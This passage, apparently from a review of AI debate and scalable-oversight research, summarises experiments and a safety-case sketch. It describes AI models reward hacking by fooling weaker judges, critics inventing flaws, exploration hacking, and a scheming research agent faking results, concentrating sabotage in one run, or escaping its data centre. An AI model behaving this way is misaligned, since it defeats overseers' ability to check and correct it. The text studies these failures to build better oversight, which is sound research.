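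Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. They also did better with debate than alone when only the debaters could read the article that a question was about. On maths, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone. These tasks are closer to complexity theory, which is about judges who lack computing power.

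Kenton and colleagues pointed out that the theory's guarantees apply only to debaters that have converged in training, and theirs had not been trained to debate. When a single consultant chose which answer to defend, judges believed it equally often whether it was right or wrong. Rewarding a consultant based on these verdicts during training would reinforce its mistakes. In debates where one side could choose its answer, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice.

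In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked how fast oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows. They measured general ability by chess-style Elo ratings from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. Their debate experiment used 20 questions from each of four datasets. Thirteen models took turns as debaters and judges, so some judges were weaker than the debaters and others were stronger.

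A model's general rating made almost no difference to how well it did as a debater, but judges with higher ratings did better on most datasets. The debater result is encouraging because it suggests that two stronger debaters can cancel out each other's persuasiveness. Engels and colleagues then estimated how often a weak model could successfully oversee a model rated 400 points higher, using the best number of intermediate models. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, and a judge who guesses would get 50%. For the other three games, which involved hidden traitors, hidden flaws in code and a simulated escape, the estimates were between 9.4% and 13.5%.

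The models' ratings spanned only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from fitted lines. The experiment does not directly test any of the theorems' conditions, because the debaters were assigned sides, received no training and had no protocol for narrowing the dispute to a small claim.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired models with weaker judges. One model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of it acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. The judge then decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also heard the first model defend its answer with no critic. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a judge can't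 do well by always agreeing.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from the critic, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
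| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less when they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, these judges had done their own checking in 61% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 53% with one.

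These results bear on two of the theorems' assumptions, that Bob can see the flaw and that the judge correctly decides the point in dispute. A stronger debater doesn't guarantee either. When critics were wrong, they had mostly accepted a wrong answer rather than invented an objection, as one would expect from two copies with the same blind spots. But the experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed together in the last two, so it can't show which matters more.

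Rebuttals after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference, but the debaters kept arguing about the same answer. This result doesn't count against the multi-round protocols, where each round moves the dispute to a smaller claim.

### Training debaters to win

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the original proposal. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model acts as judge and supplies the rewards. RLAIF tends to fail through reward hacking, where the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving at the task.

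Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths problems. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it in a limited number of words. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

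The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that and quickly overtook the judge, so the judge was weaker for most of the training. The table gives the highest accuracy Alice reached on new problems.

| Who supplied the reward | Alice's peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The judge, after reading only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after also reading Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
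| A program that knew the right answers | 77.3% |

The difference at the peak is small, but the difference afterwards matters more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and Alice kept her gains. On a task with no known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would need a training method that keeps accuracy high even if they run it for too long.

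This is evidence that training can move debaters towards useful play, but only after the developers had restricted the game. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. An honest Alice with a correct solution would have lost too, which is a failure of completeness. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left an honest critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training without such limits will probably teach the debaters to exploit the judge.

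When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge further, Alice learned to fool it sooner, but adding a round in which she answered Bob's criticism made up for this. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which Alice's accuracy rose but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms. They suggest that the results may differ because Wells and colleagues used easier problems. The model could already solve most of these, so Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

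In both experiments, Alice answered and Bob objected, with no sub-claims. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. Alice and Bob were small Llama models with one, three or eight billion parameters, and larger commercial models judged the final sub-claims. The judge was therefore stronger than the debaters, whereas oversight is meant for cases where the judge is weaker.

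As the theorem recommends, they updated Bob more often than Alice, five times for each of her updates. Bob learned to match his probabilities to the judge's verdicts on the sub-claims. It didn't work:

- Bob's probabilities showed no steady improvement. In one sample debate he put every sub-claim near 50%, even though he could read the passage.
- Alice's sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support.
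- Alice's average reward stayed near zero or below it, and she ended up behaving almost exactly like the model she had started from.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't reliably turn into something models can learn, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their data support a weaker conclusion. The smallest Alice received only about 20 updates, one every five rounds over 100 rounds of training, and a penalty discouraged her from moving far from her starting point. An Alice who hardly changes hasn't settled into a bad equilibrium. Guan and Hou also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among their limitations, and they never tested obfuscated arguments.

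The experiment tested whether ordinary training can find the equilibrium, but its debaters were too weak to split a claim sensibly. The theorem assumes calibrated probabilities about sub-claims in ordinary language, and the experiment showed that these are hard for small models to learn.

### Checking the critics

If a critic learns to win by inventing flaws, someone has to check its criticism. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. They rewarded the model for matching experts' grades of 0, 0.5 or 1, so it could earn full reward for grading a flawed proof by giving the right grade and citing an error that wasn't there.

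They trained a second model on experts' ratings of such criticisms and used it to review the grading model's criticisms. The grading model now earned a high reward only if its grade was right and the flaws it pointed out were real. The average quality score of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, though the reviewing model gave these scores. The grading model's grades were no more accurate than before.

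Shao and colleagues then used the two models to grade new proofs. Several graders looked for flaws, reviewers voted on whether each reported flaw was real, and a proof passed if the reviewers confirmed none of the flaws. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

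This supports the idea behind many debate protocols that it is easier to check a specific objection than to find one. It provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can oversee a strong AI, because the grader wasn't weaker than the model writing the proofs, which started each round as a copy of the grader. No model earned a reward for defeating an opponent, and the process started from experts' grades, which are missing where oversight is hardest.

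People seem to find objections easier to check too. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that people got 66% of maths questions from China's college entrance exam right by answering them, 83% by judging a critique of an answer, and 91% by judging a critique of a critique. Part of the improvement comes from the extra work at each level, since a majority vote on people's direct answers, with comparable effort, got 82%.

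### The safety case, claim by claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does machine-learning research inside an AI company. Developers send the agent a question, and it works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

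The argument has four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent's answers are rarely wrong.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. An agent that is rarely wrong can't do unacceptable damage in this setting.

Theory has to show that debaters of a realistic size can play the equilibrium strategies. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate as its example, though it came out shortly before that protocol was published. The protocol's theorem gives only a very large bound on Bob's strategy and no practical way to find that strategy.

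Developers can measure whether the debaters have stopped improving, but this shows only that small changes no longer help. A very different strategy might still do better. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that Stackelberg games can be solved efficiently when they are small enough to list every strategy in a table, but they call this weak evidence because debates are far too large for that.

They regard exploration hacking as the main remaining risk, though they say this is mostly a hunch, and they have no reliable way to rule it out. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, but if Bob held back before, he could do so again.

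The second claim, that answers at the equilibrium are correct, requires two things. The debate must give nearly the same answer as the full computation it stands in for, and that computation must be right even after small errors. A theorem can prove the first, but for prover-estimator debate it does so only on average, and only if most questions have stable arguments whose sub-claims Alice can answer.

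The second part depends mostly on evidence that nobody has yet. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument. Alice might also change what a word means between sub-claims, which cross-examination can expose but prover-estimator debate can't. Developers also have to show that people's systematic errors are small and that the model imitating people predicts their verdicts well. They could compare people's verdicts with known answers in maths, but the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. The model might also misrepresent people on purpose, perhaps to help the agent.

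Buhl and colleagues give no evidence for stability. They argue that unstable questions don't threaten safety because the debate returns no answer to them. In the published protocol, however, Alice always answers yes or no. Developers would have to withhold her answer when her reward is low, but the theorem limits only her average reward over all questions, not her reward on each one.

The agent may become less accurate in use, because it meets situations unlike those in training or because it behaved well only during training. In the sketch, training therefore continues during use. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. Christiano argued earlier that the total damage is limited if the training signal is perfect, each decision can do only a little harm and retraining is frequent. The developers have to measure whether they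 retrain often enough. This part of the case fails if one bad action could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late.

**Low stakes.** The last claim combines the error rate with an estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 30. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But a scheming agent wouldn't spread its errors evenly. It could behave perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth, and still average a 1% error rate.

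Retraining during a run and debating the final paper several times would make this harder, but the theorem for prover-estimator debate doesn't rule it out. A guarantee for each question, like the one for debate with a sensitivity check, would fit this part of the case better.

A paper can also mislead without containing a false statement, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that asking whether it contains untrue claims may not catch this. More generally, Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else a debate conveys.

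*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI safety cases mostly justify a finished system. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because training continues during deployment. But Buhl and colleagues name three kinds of harm (sabotaged research, malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre) and work through only the first. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.
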